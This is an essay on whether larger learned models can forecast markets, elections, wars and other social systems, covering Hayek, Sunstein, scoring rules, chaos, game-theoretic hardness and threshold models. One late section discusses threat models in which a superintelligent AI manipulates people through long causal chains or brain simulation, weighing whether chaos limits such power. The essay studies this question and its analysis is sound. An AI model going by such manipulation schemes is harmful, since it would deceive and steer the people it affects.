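# Can larger learned models predict markets, politics and other social systems?

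## What is being claimed, and how is a prediction scored?

Social forecasting means predicting what groups of people will do, such as what traders will pay for a share next month, which party voters will elect, whether two governments will go to war, or how fast an economy will grow. Economists have built statistical models for some of these questions since the 1930s. Most such models are learned models, meaning that a computer fits their parameters to past data. They range from regressions with three coefficients to large language models, which have billions of parameters and learn from an enormous body of text.

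The largest learned models have improved mostly through scaling, which means increasing their parameters, their training data or the computation they use. Researchers and other writers disagree about whether scaling will improve predictions of politics and markets as it improved translation and programming. Some argue that it cannot, because a society contains so many people, who watch and respond to one another so closely, that the difficulty of modelling it grows exponentially. They think a model that can learn only from the past will fail to predict a society, however large the model becomes.

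In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026) concludes that social and political prediction will stay less accurate than weather forecasting. Brenner, who once ran counterintelligence policy for the United States government, is worried about surprise attacks. He points out that AI systems lack data on hard targets such as North Korea, that they can train only on past events, and that governments react to each other's moves, whereas the weather does not change because people prepare for it. His conclusion may be right, but each of these reasons could be true or false independently of the others.

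### One claim, three arguments

According to the computation argument, even a forecaster who knew every relevant fact could not work out what follows from them. Researchers call a system intractable when deriving its exact behaviour would take an infeasible amount of computation. Testing the argument means finding out how fast the required computation grows as people are added to the system, and whether a rough answer takes much less computation than an exact one.

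The information argument is that the forecaster never has the relevant facts. They are known only to individuals, or nobody wrote them down, and unlimited computation would not supply them. The test of this argument is to give a forecaster more facts and see whether the error falls.

The changing-rules argument is that a model learns how inputs and outcomes were related in the past, but people later behave differently, sometimes because they have seen the forecast. This change is usually called distribution shift. One can look for it by training a model on data up to some date and measuring how its accuracy changes on events further past that date.

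The remedy depends on which of these is at work, and Brenner's example from the Cuban missile crisis shows how easy they are to confuse. For 38 days in 1962, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had placed no offensive missiles there, because it had never done such a thing before. Brenner uses the case to warn against predicting from historical data, but the analysts relied on precedent because they had no photographs. When the flights resumed, new photographs showed the missiles, which helped more than any improvement in reasoning from Soviet precedent could have.

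### Hayek on knowledge that nobody collects

The information argument comes from the socialist calculation debate, a dispute that began in the 1920s over whether a planning board could run an economy without market prices. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that the planner's problem would be one of pure logic if a single mind held all the data, but he objected that no single mind ever does. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, whose skill an employer is wasting, or where there is surplus stock. One of his examples is the shipper who makes a living by filling space on tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-full.

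Hayek thought that this knowledge, by its nature, could not enter statistics at all. A statistician has to group items that differ in location and quality as one resource, and those differences may be exactly what a particular decision depends on.

Hayek argued that an economy works through prices. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Users then economise, makers of substitutes produce more, and users of those substitutes adjust in turn, though hardly any of these people know why the price rose. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications system in which each producer needs to watch only a few dials.

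This argument was about planning, and it does not carry over to forecasting unchanged. A planner has to decide where each machine goes, but a forecaster of next year's output needs only the total. Hayek observed that such aggregates are far more stable than the details. He thought the flow of goods stays steady because people constantly make adjustments, with B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver, and not because of the law of large numbers. If so, a forecaster may be able to rely on this stability without knowing who A and B are.

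In his 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", Hayek distinguished between predicting a detail and predicting a pattern. Biologists cannot use the theory of evolution to predict which species will appear next, but the theory does rule some things out, such as horses beginning to bear winged foals. Hayek thought that economics was mostly in the same position. An economist can predict that a price ceiling below the market price will cause shortages, but not which shop will run out on Tuesday. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek argued that the measurable aspects of events are necessarily limited in fields that deal with essentially complex phenomena.

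*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, Scott Scheall's study of Hayek's method, separates this data problem from a theory problem, which is that a model of a complex phenomenon may be too underspecified for anyone to infer the outcome from it, even with all the data. Learned models change the theory problem a good deal, because training searches for a theory that nobody has to write down, but they don't change the data problem.

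### Sunstein's "AI calculation debate"

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, applies Hayek's argument against central planning to algorithms. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he lists what may defeat an algorithm: social interaction, context and mood, preferences that people conceal, sudden shocks such as a pandemic, and knowledge that only people on the spot have. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he says that the debates over planning and AI are in important respects the same. He also says that no human or machine could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. In his next book, *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), he expects this limit to hold for the indefinite future.

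In a talk about the book, reported by Harvard Law School, Sunstein discussed his three favourite cases: revolutions, hit songs and romance. Revolutions are hard to foresee because the enthusiasm or anger that drives them is inside people's heads, where an algorithm cannot detect it. Hit songs depend on accidents. The singer Connie Converse was barely recognised when she vanished in 1974. Decades later a New York radio station happened to play one of her tracks, a student who heard it tracked down her brother, and a release of her recordings, a newspaper article and a book followed. On romance, Sunstein likes a comparison from social scientists who wrote that attraction may be less like a chemical reaction than like an earthquake. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) adds, from his working paper, that whether two people fall for each other may depend on that morning's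 weather or on something from childhood.

In *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever*, an essay in the magazine Liberties, Sunstein argues that predictions fail because information is missing, not because events are random. Anyone who knew everything relevant about a coin toss, he says, could call it correctly. Brenner disagrees, holding that the future is contingent and that one present state can lead to several futures. The disagreement makes no practical difference to a forecaster who has to work with the facts available.

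More importantly, Sunstein concedes that some human conduct is predictable. He told his Harvard audience that algorithms beat judges at deciding whom to release on bail, citing a study by his colleague Crystal Yang in which only 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Whether a defendant will flee also depends on private thoughts and social life, but it seems to differ from a revolution in having many more comparable past cases.

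Sunstein also allows, as The Regulatory Review reports, that a powerful AI with a rich enough dataset might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome in a complex system, and that the ranges may narrow over time. He insists only that for some problems they will not narrow meaningfully. This claim is much weaker than the "actual impossibility" of prediction that he takes from Hayek's 1964 essay, and more interesting, because researchers can measure whether the ranges narrow. The list of famous surprises cannot show this. Sunstein picked Obama and Swift after the fact, from among thousands of politicians and singers who did not succeed, and a forecaster who gave each of them a small chance may have been right to do so.

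### How much of the knowledge is already on record

The obvious reply to Hayek and Sunstein is that much dispersed knowledge no longer stays dispersed. Part of this reply comes from Hayek himself. If prices condense what thousands of people know about tin, a forecaster can use that knowledge by reading the price. Shops now also log each purchase and phones log where their owners go, so statisticians can often avoid the lumping together that Hayek thought unavoidable.

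Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, raised the possibility that AI has fundamentally changed the problem Hayek described, even if Hayek was right that a decentralised economy is desirable. In *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data* (New Left Review), Evgeny Morozov discusses a pro-capitalist book that makes the bolder claim that data will replace prices as the economy's main organising principle. The preprint *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem* argues that people who declare Hayek's problem obsolete have misjudged what kind of knowledge large models have. Economists in Hayek's tradition add that some knowledge does not exist until people trade, so it cannot be collected beforehand.

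That last objection is strong against planning but weaker against forecasting, because a forecaster can let the trading happen and watch it. Prices, however, leave out some information. Hayek thought it a virtue that users of tin need not know why it has become scarce, but somebody predicting next year's price would want to know whether the cause was a two-week strike or a new industry. And no market prices a stranger's mood or a general's private doubts. The reply shows that the information argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 1945, and scored forecasts are needed to measure how much.

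### Scoring a forecast

A forecast of an uncertain event is best given as a probability, but a single outcome cannot show whether that probability was right. Even if 70% is the right probability, the event will fail to happen about three times in ten. Scoring a forecaster therefore means averaging a penalty over many forecasts, based on how far each probability was from the outcome.

The commonest penalty is the Brier score. Code the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, take the gap between the forecast and the outcome, and square it; the score is the average, and lower is better. Take an event whose true probability is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% pays 0.09 when it happens (0.3 squared) and 0.49 when it does not (0.7 squared), which comes to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Nobody can expect to do better without knowing more about the event. In general, for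 a true probability $p$ and a forecast $q$,

$$\text{expected Brier score} = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2 .$$

If an event happens seven times in ten, a forecaster who always says 70% has an average Brier score of 0.21. One who always says 50% scores 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, as does one who always says 90%. One who always says 100% scores 0.30, which is worse than always saying 50%. The gap between knowing the exact odds and having no opinion is only 0.04, so small differences in Brier scores can mean a lot.

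Raw scores also mislead across different kinds of question. Suppose a coup happens in 1 of every 100 comparable country-years. That frequency is the base rate, and a forecaster who does nothing except repeat it will average about 0.0099. The number looks superb, and there is no insight behind it. For close elections the same score would be astonishing. The fix is to report skill, the proportional improvement on some simple baseline:

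$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the model}}{\text{score of the baseline}} .$$

In the 70% example, the best possible forecaster has a skill of 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 16%, relative to someone who always says 50%, and zero relative to someone who knows that such events happen 70% of the time.

For quantities such as growth or a share's return, researchers generally report R², which has the same form, with squared errors in place of Brier scores. The most useful version is the out-of-sample R², computed on data the model was not fitted to, because a flexible enough model can match its training data almost perfectly even if it predicts new data badly. If the baseline's squared errors on new data add up to 100 and the model's to 80, the out-of-sample R² is 0.2. If the model's add up to 120, it is −0.2, meaning the baseline was more accurate. The score therefore depends on which baseline the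 researchers chose. A model of tomorrow's share price will easily beat the average price of the past ten years but may still lose to the forecast that tomorrow's price will equal today's.

### The error that a better model cannot remove

Squared errors are convenient, but a different penalty gives a cleaner account of where error comes from. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Write $Y$ for the outcome, $X$ for everything the forecaster knows, $p^*$ for the true probabilities of the outcomes given $X$, and $q$ for the model's probabilities. Since $-\log q$ equals $-\log p^*$ plus $\log(p^*/q)$, taking averages gives

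$$\text{expected log loss} = H(Y \mid X) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, q)\right].$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy of the outcome given the information, which is the average loss of a forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The identity is standard in information theory, and *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) works out what it implies for forecasters. For the 70% event, the entropy is 0.611 in natural logarithms. A forecaster who says 50% loses 0.693, and the extra 0.082 is the divergence.

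The entropy term does not depend on the model, $q$. More parameters or more computation can bring $q$ closer to $p^*$, but once $q$ matches $p^*$ they cannot improve the score any further. Catt calls this "complexity futility". The entropy is the irreducible error, but it is irreducible only for a given $X$. Adding information to $X$ can lower it, as the film from Cuba did. If events with a 70% base rate are an even mixture of two kinds, one with a 95% chance and one with a 45% chance, then information that distinguishes the two kinds lowers the average entropy from 0.611 to 0.443 and the best attainable Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.15. The gain holds only on average, because the forecaster becomes less sure about events of the 45% kind.

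The floor also depends on the forecast horizon, the time between the forecast and the outcome, but it need not rise steadily as the horizon lengthens. In Catt's example, the forecaster sees only the current value of a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle. The most any method could gain over the base rates is 0.14 one month ahead, almost nothing at six months, and roughly 0.5 at twelve.

We can't tell from this how high the floor is for wars or share prices. Estimating it directly requires long, stable series with few inputs, and a change of regime can make an old estimate useless, as Catt (2026) notes in *On the Limits of Prediction*. Researchers instead have the error of the best model so far, which in expectation is at or above the floor, so a run of failures never proves that the floor has been reached. Catt calls some forecasts information-limited and others model-limited, but it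 is hard to tell from a bad forecast which kind it is.

Two of the three arguments attribute the error to divergence, and the third attributes it to entropy. If the computation is too large, the forecaster has the facts but cannot compute $p^*$ from them, which produces divergence. Changing rules also produce divergence, because the model has learned an old $p^*$ that no longer applies. Missing information raises the entropy. Sunstein's "not ever" could be literally true only in this last case, and only for as long as the facts remain unavailable.

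"More data" is ambiguous for the same reason. Data from a thousand more past elections would reduce divergence by helping a model learn how polls relate to results, while a new poll for the election being predicted would lower the entropy. Scaling a language model often does both, because larger models are usually trained on more text, and more recent text. When a larger model's error falls, we can't tell from that alone which term has shrunk.

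## Does prediction become exponentially harder as more people interact?

People who say societies are exponentially hard to model usually have one of four mathematical results in mind. All four are correct, and they describe how many states a group can be in, how fast a measurement error grows, how long history takes to repeat itself, and how much work it takes to solve a game. Only the last is strictly about computation, and the growth of a measurement error need not depend on the number of people.

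### Counting every possible state

If each of $n$ people picks one of $k$ options, the group has $k^n$ possible states. For 100 people with two options each, that is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and each extra person doubles the number. A computer that checked a billion states a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

This proves that nobody can list a separate probability for each state, and that past data will contain hardly any of the states. A forecaster therefore has to assume that similar states behave similarly. But the number of states doesn't prove that the group is unpredictable. If the 100 people decide independently, 100 probabilities are enough to fix the probability of all $10^{30}$ states. If each pair of people can also influence each other, a simple model needs another 4,950 numbers, one per pair. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number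 of people, not exponentially. Influence might run through larger groups in ways that no pairwise model captures, but somebody would have to show that from data, not by counting states.

A forecaster can answer a question about a group without examining every possible state. Suppose the question is whether a majority will vote yes, and a model can simulate the group. A computer can run the model 10,000 times and count the runs in which a majority votes yes. The resulting probability has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, whether the group has a hundred members or a million. Larger groups make each run slower and rare outcomes need more runs, but neither requires anywhere near $k^n$ steps of computation.

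The board game Go has 361 points, each of which is black, white or empty, so there are $3^{361}$ arrangements, or about $10^{172}$ (not all of them legal). Programs nonetheless play far better than any human, as the essayist Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Go programs have the complete rules and can play themselves millions of times. Societies are hard to predict because forecasters have no such rules or practice, not because there are too many possible states.

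### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially over time. Write $\delta_0$ for the initial error and $\lambda$ for the Lyapunov exponent, which is the rate at which errors grow. After a time $t$ the error is about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, $\Delta$. Solving for the time gives the horizon, as Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues (2012) explain in *The prediction of future from the past*:

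$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the precision of measurement. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely lengthens the horizon by only $\ln(1000)/\lambda$, or about $6.9/\lambda$. If errors double every two days, $\lambda$ is about 0.35 per day, and each thousandfold improvement adds about 20 days.

The number of people does not appear in this formula. The most famous chaotic system, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, has only three variables. Adding people to a society might raise or lower $\lambda$, and the mathematics of chaos doesn't determine which.

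Chaos also limits prediction more through a lack of information than through a lack of computing power. A forecaster with the right equations and a fast enough computer may still not know the starting state to enough decimal places, which adds to the irreducible error.

Learned models can still predict well up to the horizon. *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (Sanjuán, 2020) describes work by the physicist Edward Ott and his collaborators, who trained a model on data from the solution of an equation used to study turbulence, without giving it the equation. The model predicted the system for eight Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is $1/\lambda$), and combining it with a conventional model extended this to twelve. This is consistent with the formula. A horizon of eight Lyapunov times requires an initial error of about one three-thousandth of the tolerance,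 since $e^8$ is roughly 3,000. Data from a simulated equation can be that precise, but opinion polls, with errors of a few percentage points, are too imprecise.

It is unclear how much of this applies to societies. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review by a group that researches the future of AI, finds some of the clearest evidence in traffic, where flow rates can vary chaotically. It also cites some evidence from financial markets, but cautions that chaos in a system with many variables is hard to tell from noise, and that traders who found a pattern would trade on it until it disappeared. The review concludes that societies plausibly have both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour, depending on the circumstances and what one measures. Nobody has a reliable value of $\lambda$ for a parliament or a currency, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how many months ahead an election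 becomes unpredictable.

Past the horizon, a forecaster can still give good probabilities. Nobody can predict the path of a tumbling die, but one in six is the right forecast for each face. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another AI Impacts publication, Heninger and Johnson (2023) accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable when the details are not. The exceptions they name are non-stationary systems, whose statistics drift unpredictably, and multistable systems, which can settle into quite different patterns of behaviour depending on how they start. I expect both in politics. A government under pressure may recover or collapse, and long-run averages from stable years are little help in predicting which.

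### Waiting for history to repeat

A forecaster without a theory can look for a past moment that resembles the present and assume that the same things will follow. Lorenz expressed this idea mathematically as the method of analogues, but a close match may take a very long time to turn up.

How long depends on a result called Kac's lemma. If a system spends one thousandth of its time in some region, then on average it returns there once every thousand observations. Now let the region be everything within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of today's state, in a system with $D$ dimensions. The match has to hold in every dimension at once, so the system spends a share of roughly $\varepsilon^D$ of its time there, and the average wait, counted in observations, is about

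$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{D}.$$

Finding a past state that matches the present one within 5% takes about $20^5$, or 3.2 million, observations in a system with five dimensions, and $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, in a system with ten. At one observation a day, that would take about 8,800 years for five dimensions and about 28 billion years for ten, roughly twice the age of the universe. Cecconi and colleagues stress that this difficulty does not depend on chaos, since a perfectly regular system with enough dimensions would be just as hard to predict from its past.

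But $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, which can be much smaller than the number of variables. Cecconi and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy atmosphere, a ring of variables that each respond to their neighbours. They generated up to 10 million states and counted how many came close to each of 1,000 reference states. With 20 variables, the effective dimension was 6.6, and they found matches only to within about 1% of the system's full range. With 21 variables, it was 3.1, and they found matches to within about 0.01%. Adding a variable had made prediction from the past far easier. They chose the settings to produce this odd result, and $D$ normally rises as a system grows. Still, we can't infer how hard a population is to forecast from its size without knowing $D$. Tides are a real system that can be predicted from the past. According to *Prediction and Inference* (2024), people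 in the 19th century could already compile tide tables for any location from records of past tides.

$D$ is hard to measure for a society. In *Contraction versus Recurrence*, a single-author preprint, Popovich (2026) repeats an older warning that an estimate from $N$ observations cannot credibly exceed $2\log_{10}N$. Sixty years of monthly economic data contain 720 observations, which puts the ceiling at about 5.7. A dimension of five estimated from such data could reflect the economy or only the length of the record. One standard procedure that Popovich tested gave a dimension of about eight for pure random noise.

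The exponential wait applies to a forecaster who needs the whole state to recur. Popovich compares this with fitting a rule for how the system moves and correcting the estimate after each observation. On Lorenz's three-variable system, waiting for a match to within one part in a million would take an estimated 2 trillion steps, while the fitted rule settled to a tolerance of one in a million after 107 steps. The two tolerances measure different things, so the ratio means little. The 2 trillion figure is also an extrapolation. In Popovich's measurements, each halving of the tolerance multiplied the wait by about 2.7, while the theory implies about four. He attributes such gaps to short runs and the sampling rate. The fitting method works only for systems with few effective dimensions, and it does not extend how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted.

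Despite these doubts, forecasters who know a system's general rules don't need a past case that closely matches the present. Weather forecasters stopped relying on old weather maps once they could solve the equations of the atmosphere. Similarly, an economist can learn how households respond to higher interest rates from many partly similar episodes, without waiting for a year just like this one. A learned model faces the exponentially long wait for a close match if it has only memorised cases instead of learning such reusable rules.

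### Equilibria that nobody can compute

The fourth result comes from game theory, which studies situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may randomise. Economists often use the equilibrium to predict what people will do.

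Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009) that finding a Nash equilibrium is "PPAD-complete". PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. The standard picture is a huge network of separate lines, where you start at one end of a line and have to find another end, which must exist. If each point has a label of $n$ binary digits, the network can have $2^n$ points, or about $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 100, and following the line could take you through a large share of them. "Complete" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

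The theorem is about the worst case. If the common belief is right, no method is fast on every game, but the games people actually play may not be among the hard ones. Gwern gives the example of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which is also hard in the worst case. For 85,900 cities, the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits, yet researchers have found the shortest route for one set of that size. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Nobody can be sure that markets can be approximated this well, but the theorem gives no reason to think they can't.

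A more basic problem with using the theorem against forecasters is that the people in a market can't compute a hard equilibrium either. If a supercomputer would need longer than the age of the universe to find it, then traders have not found it, and their behaviour must come from something simpler, such as habit, imitation or trial and error. Forecasters have to predict that behaviour, not the equilibrium. So the hardness result counts more against economic theories that assume people reach equilibrium than against prediction.

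Simpler behaviour can still be unpredictable, as Galla and Farmer showed in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011). They simulated two players who repeatedly played the same game, each with 50 possible moves. Each player favoured moves that had done well, following a learning rule with no randomness. Depending on the rule's settings, the players' strategies could fall into a repeating cycle or wander chaotically through a space of 98 dimensions (49 free probabilities for each player). In the most complex case, a move could be almost unused for long periods, with a probability as low as $10^{-72}$, and then suddenly become common.

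High-dimensional chaos is hard to forecast because chaos shortens the forecast horizon and the high dimension makes past analogues useless. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports chaos even when each player has only two moves instead of 50, although that chaos is low-dimensional, which makes it easier to learn from the past. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the analysis to more than two players and finds that chaos is common. These papers come closer than any theorem about equilibria to supporting the claim that interaction makes people unpredictable. But all of them concern simulated players, and the 2017 paper raises the question of whether real people learn this way and whether the chaos would appear in experiments.

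### Computation without a shortcut

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram makes a related argument that is not about exponential growth. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to work through its steps. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that such processes are common because the system and the forecaster are both computing, and the forecaster's computations are generally no more sophisticated than the system's. He proposes this as a general principle, not as a theorem about societies.

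Wolfram tested a neural network on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at each step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The network had about 800,000 parameters and trained on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. It was given the first half of a pattern and had to continue it. It mostly succeeded on simple patterns, but on complicated ones it was often vaguely right and wrong in the details, and one mistake led to others. More training helped up to a point. Wolfram expected little further improvement, but the network's error had sometimes dropped suddenly, so he could not rule out more such drops. The network was also small by current standards, which is another reason not to treat its performance as an upper limit.

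A program given the rule could have continued the pattern perfectly. A block 64 cells wide and 64 steps long has 4,096 cells, which a laptop could compute almost instantly. Irreducibility means that no steps can be skipped, but the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The network did poorly because it was being used to find a shortcut. Someone forecasting a society has neither the rule nor the exact starting state. With both, the remaining computation might be long without being exponentially long.

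Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that can be worked out with little computation. He thinks science has mostly been the search for these pockets, and that AI may help to find more. On this view, next year's unemployment rate might be predictable even if the contents of next year's newspapers are not, but his argument doesn't provide a way to tell in advance which questions are easy.

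### What it would mean for very capable AI

Some writers use these results to argue about how powerful an AI could become. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) makes a cautious version of the argument by comparing three games. Humans already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so greater intelligence would not improve their play. It would help a great deal at chess. At pinball, no player, however intelligent, can plan more than a few bounces ahead. If much of social life is like pinball, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would have less of an advantage than people expect.

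AI Impacts applies this to stories in which an AI slightly alters one person's tone of voice to set off a long chain of events that ends in catastrophe. It calls such plans ridiculous, because an unpredictable process would intervene somewhere along the chain. It also doubts that an AI could manipulate people by simulating their brains. Errors in chaotic neural activity typically grow on a timescale of less than a second, so even an excellent copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. AI Impacts concedes that one can often predict what people will do without simulating any neurons, for example that a colleague will come to work on Monday.

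In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a machine with general intelligence would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system. Emulation, they say, requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They conclude that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, in the way that no algorithm can solve the halting problem (deciding for every program whether it will ever stop). They regard AI's success at Go as a special case because a game has fixed rules and few dimensions.

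If Landgrebe and Smith's premise about complex systems is true of brains, it should also be true of societies. But the premise concerns models accurate enough to replace the original system. A forecaster who can say 70% where others say 50% is useful well before meeting that standard, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that predictive models exist for some features of infectious diseases. Their other premise, that a machine must emulate the brain to match it, now looks weaker. Their book has a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail", but language models now hold fluent conversations although nobody built them by modelling a brain. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that fluency is not mastery, but they would still need a new reason to think that machines fall short because they lack a brain model.

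Critics of the chaos argument say it would also imply that humans could achieve little, yet humans have built cities and gone to the moon without being able to predict the chaotic systems around them. A limit on prediction would prevent an AI from far surpassing humans only if humans had already found most of the predictable structure in the world. The real disagreement seems to be about how much is left to find, which neither side has shown.

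Gwern adds that a small advantage can matter a great deal over repeated contests. He calculates from chess ratings that a leading program of 2016 would have an expected score of about 94% per game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. He concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent, which AI Impacts would probably accept. The chess example depends on playing several games. Somebody with slightly better judgement about wars may see only a few in a lifetime, and luck could easily hide the advantage.

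One reply is that people can sometimes steer a system they cannot predict. Gwern cites a remark, usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. Suppose that each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its position by five. An initial error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, then grows to 2.4 centimetres in 12 bounces, so nobody can plan a longer path in advance. But a device that nudged the ball back on course after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce ahead, because each nudge would keep the error from building up.

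According to AI Impacts, this kind of control works only if the corrections come faster than the errors grow and act on the same sort of thing that causes the errors. If chaos in the brain amplifies the random motion of molecules, an outsider would have to intervene inside the brain at the scale of atoms, which is hopeless. If the randomness averages out at some larger scale, most of the uncertainty comes from the person's surroundings, which are easier to influence.

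Steering doesn't help someone who can only forecast, because it requires the power to act. But when someone else can steer a system, it can become easier to forecast. A central bank that raises interest rates whenever inflation climbs does not need to foresee each shock, and if it does its job well, an outsider can predict inflation fairly well by quoting the bank's target. But wars and elections have at least two sides trying to steer towards different outcomes, and each side's correction is a new disturbance for the other.

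## Does a forecaster have to model every person?

Someone who predicts inflation by quoting the central bank's target doesn't need to know anything about individual shoppers. Most forecasting questions about societies are about a total or an average, such as a growth rate or a vote share. A forecaster can ignore the individuals behind these figures if the unpredictable parts of their behavior cancel out, and a short calculation shows when they do.

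### How a small correlation undoes a large number

Suppose a million people vote in a referendum, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, whatever the others do. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a single vote has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The variances of independent votes add up, so the share of yes votes among $n$ people has a variance of $0.25/n$ and a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For a million voters, that is 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. A forecaster who knows nothing about any individual voter can predict 50% and be within a tenth of a percentage point about 95% of the time.

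Now suppose that every pair of votes has a correlation of $\rho$. Each vote varies together with $n-1$ others, and the variance becomes

$$\text{variance of the vote share} = \frac{0.25}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right].$$

If $\rho$ is only 0.01, the bracket comes to about 10,000, the variance is 0.0025, and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, a hundred times larger than before. The million voters are then no more predictable than 100 independent voters. Adding more voters barely reduces the standard deviation, because it approaches $0.5\sqrt{\rho}$ for large $n$.

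Two neighbours would vote the same way 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, so nobody could notice such a weak correlation by watching them. A single event that affects everybody could produce this correlation. Suppose good economic news on the eve of the vote would raise each person's chance of voting yes to 55%, bad news would lower it to 45%, and the two are equally likely. Any two votes then have a correlation of 0.01. For a forecaster who hasn't heard the news, the yes share has a standard deviation of 5 points. Once she hears it, the standard deviation drops back to 0.05 points, although she still can't say how any one person will vote. If she can't judge how voters took the news, she could estimate the yes share from a random sample of 10,000 voters, with a standard error of half a point.

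Predictability depends more on shared influences than on the number of people. A forecaster therefore gains far more from measuring one shared influence than from learning thousands of voters' private reasons.

Correlation can also make a total steadier. When Hayek's supplier B steps in because A has failed to deliver, their deliveries are negatively correlated. In the formula, the variance of total supply reaches zero when $\rho$ is $-1/(n-1)$. For a million suppliers that is about minus one millionth, so a very slight tendency to make up for one another's failures would be enough to keep the total constant.

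But correlations change. In *Radical Complexity* (2021), Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist who chairs the investment firm Capital Fund Management, points out that American shares and government bonds tended to move together from 1965 to 1997, then in opposite directions for more than two decades. Shares also become more correlated with one another when the market falls. Estimating all the correlations among a few thousand shares would take about 50 years of daily prices, longer than many of the companies have existed.

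### A riot that depends on one person

The voters in this example respond to the news but not to one another. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) worked out what can happen when people do. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins in. Somebody with a threshold of zero will start a riot alone.

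In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 people riot. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. This replacement raises the average threshold from 49.50 to 49.51 and reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

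The general rule is short. Let $F(x)$ be the share of people whose threshold is $x$ or lower, and let $r_t$ be the share rioting at step $t$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t),$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$.

A crowd with exactly one person at each threshold is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped (normal) distribution with an average threshold of 25. As he increased its standard deviation, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Well below that value, a forecaster needs only a rough idea of the crowd, since any standard deviation up to 10 gives less than 1% rioting. A rough idea is not enough close to 12.2, because solving the equation gives about 4% rioting for a standard deviation of 12 and nearly everybody for 13. A survey of 100 people would measure the standard deviation with an error of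 about 0.9, which is too imprecise to tell these two crowds apart.

Chance can matter as much as the kind of people in a city, so two cities with identical populations could have quite different histories. Granovetter considered random crowds of 100 drawn from a population in which all thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0 and no riot starts. In another 14%, one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter also ran simulations in which friends had more influence than strangers, and the original riot of 100 people most often shrank to one person.

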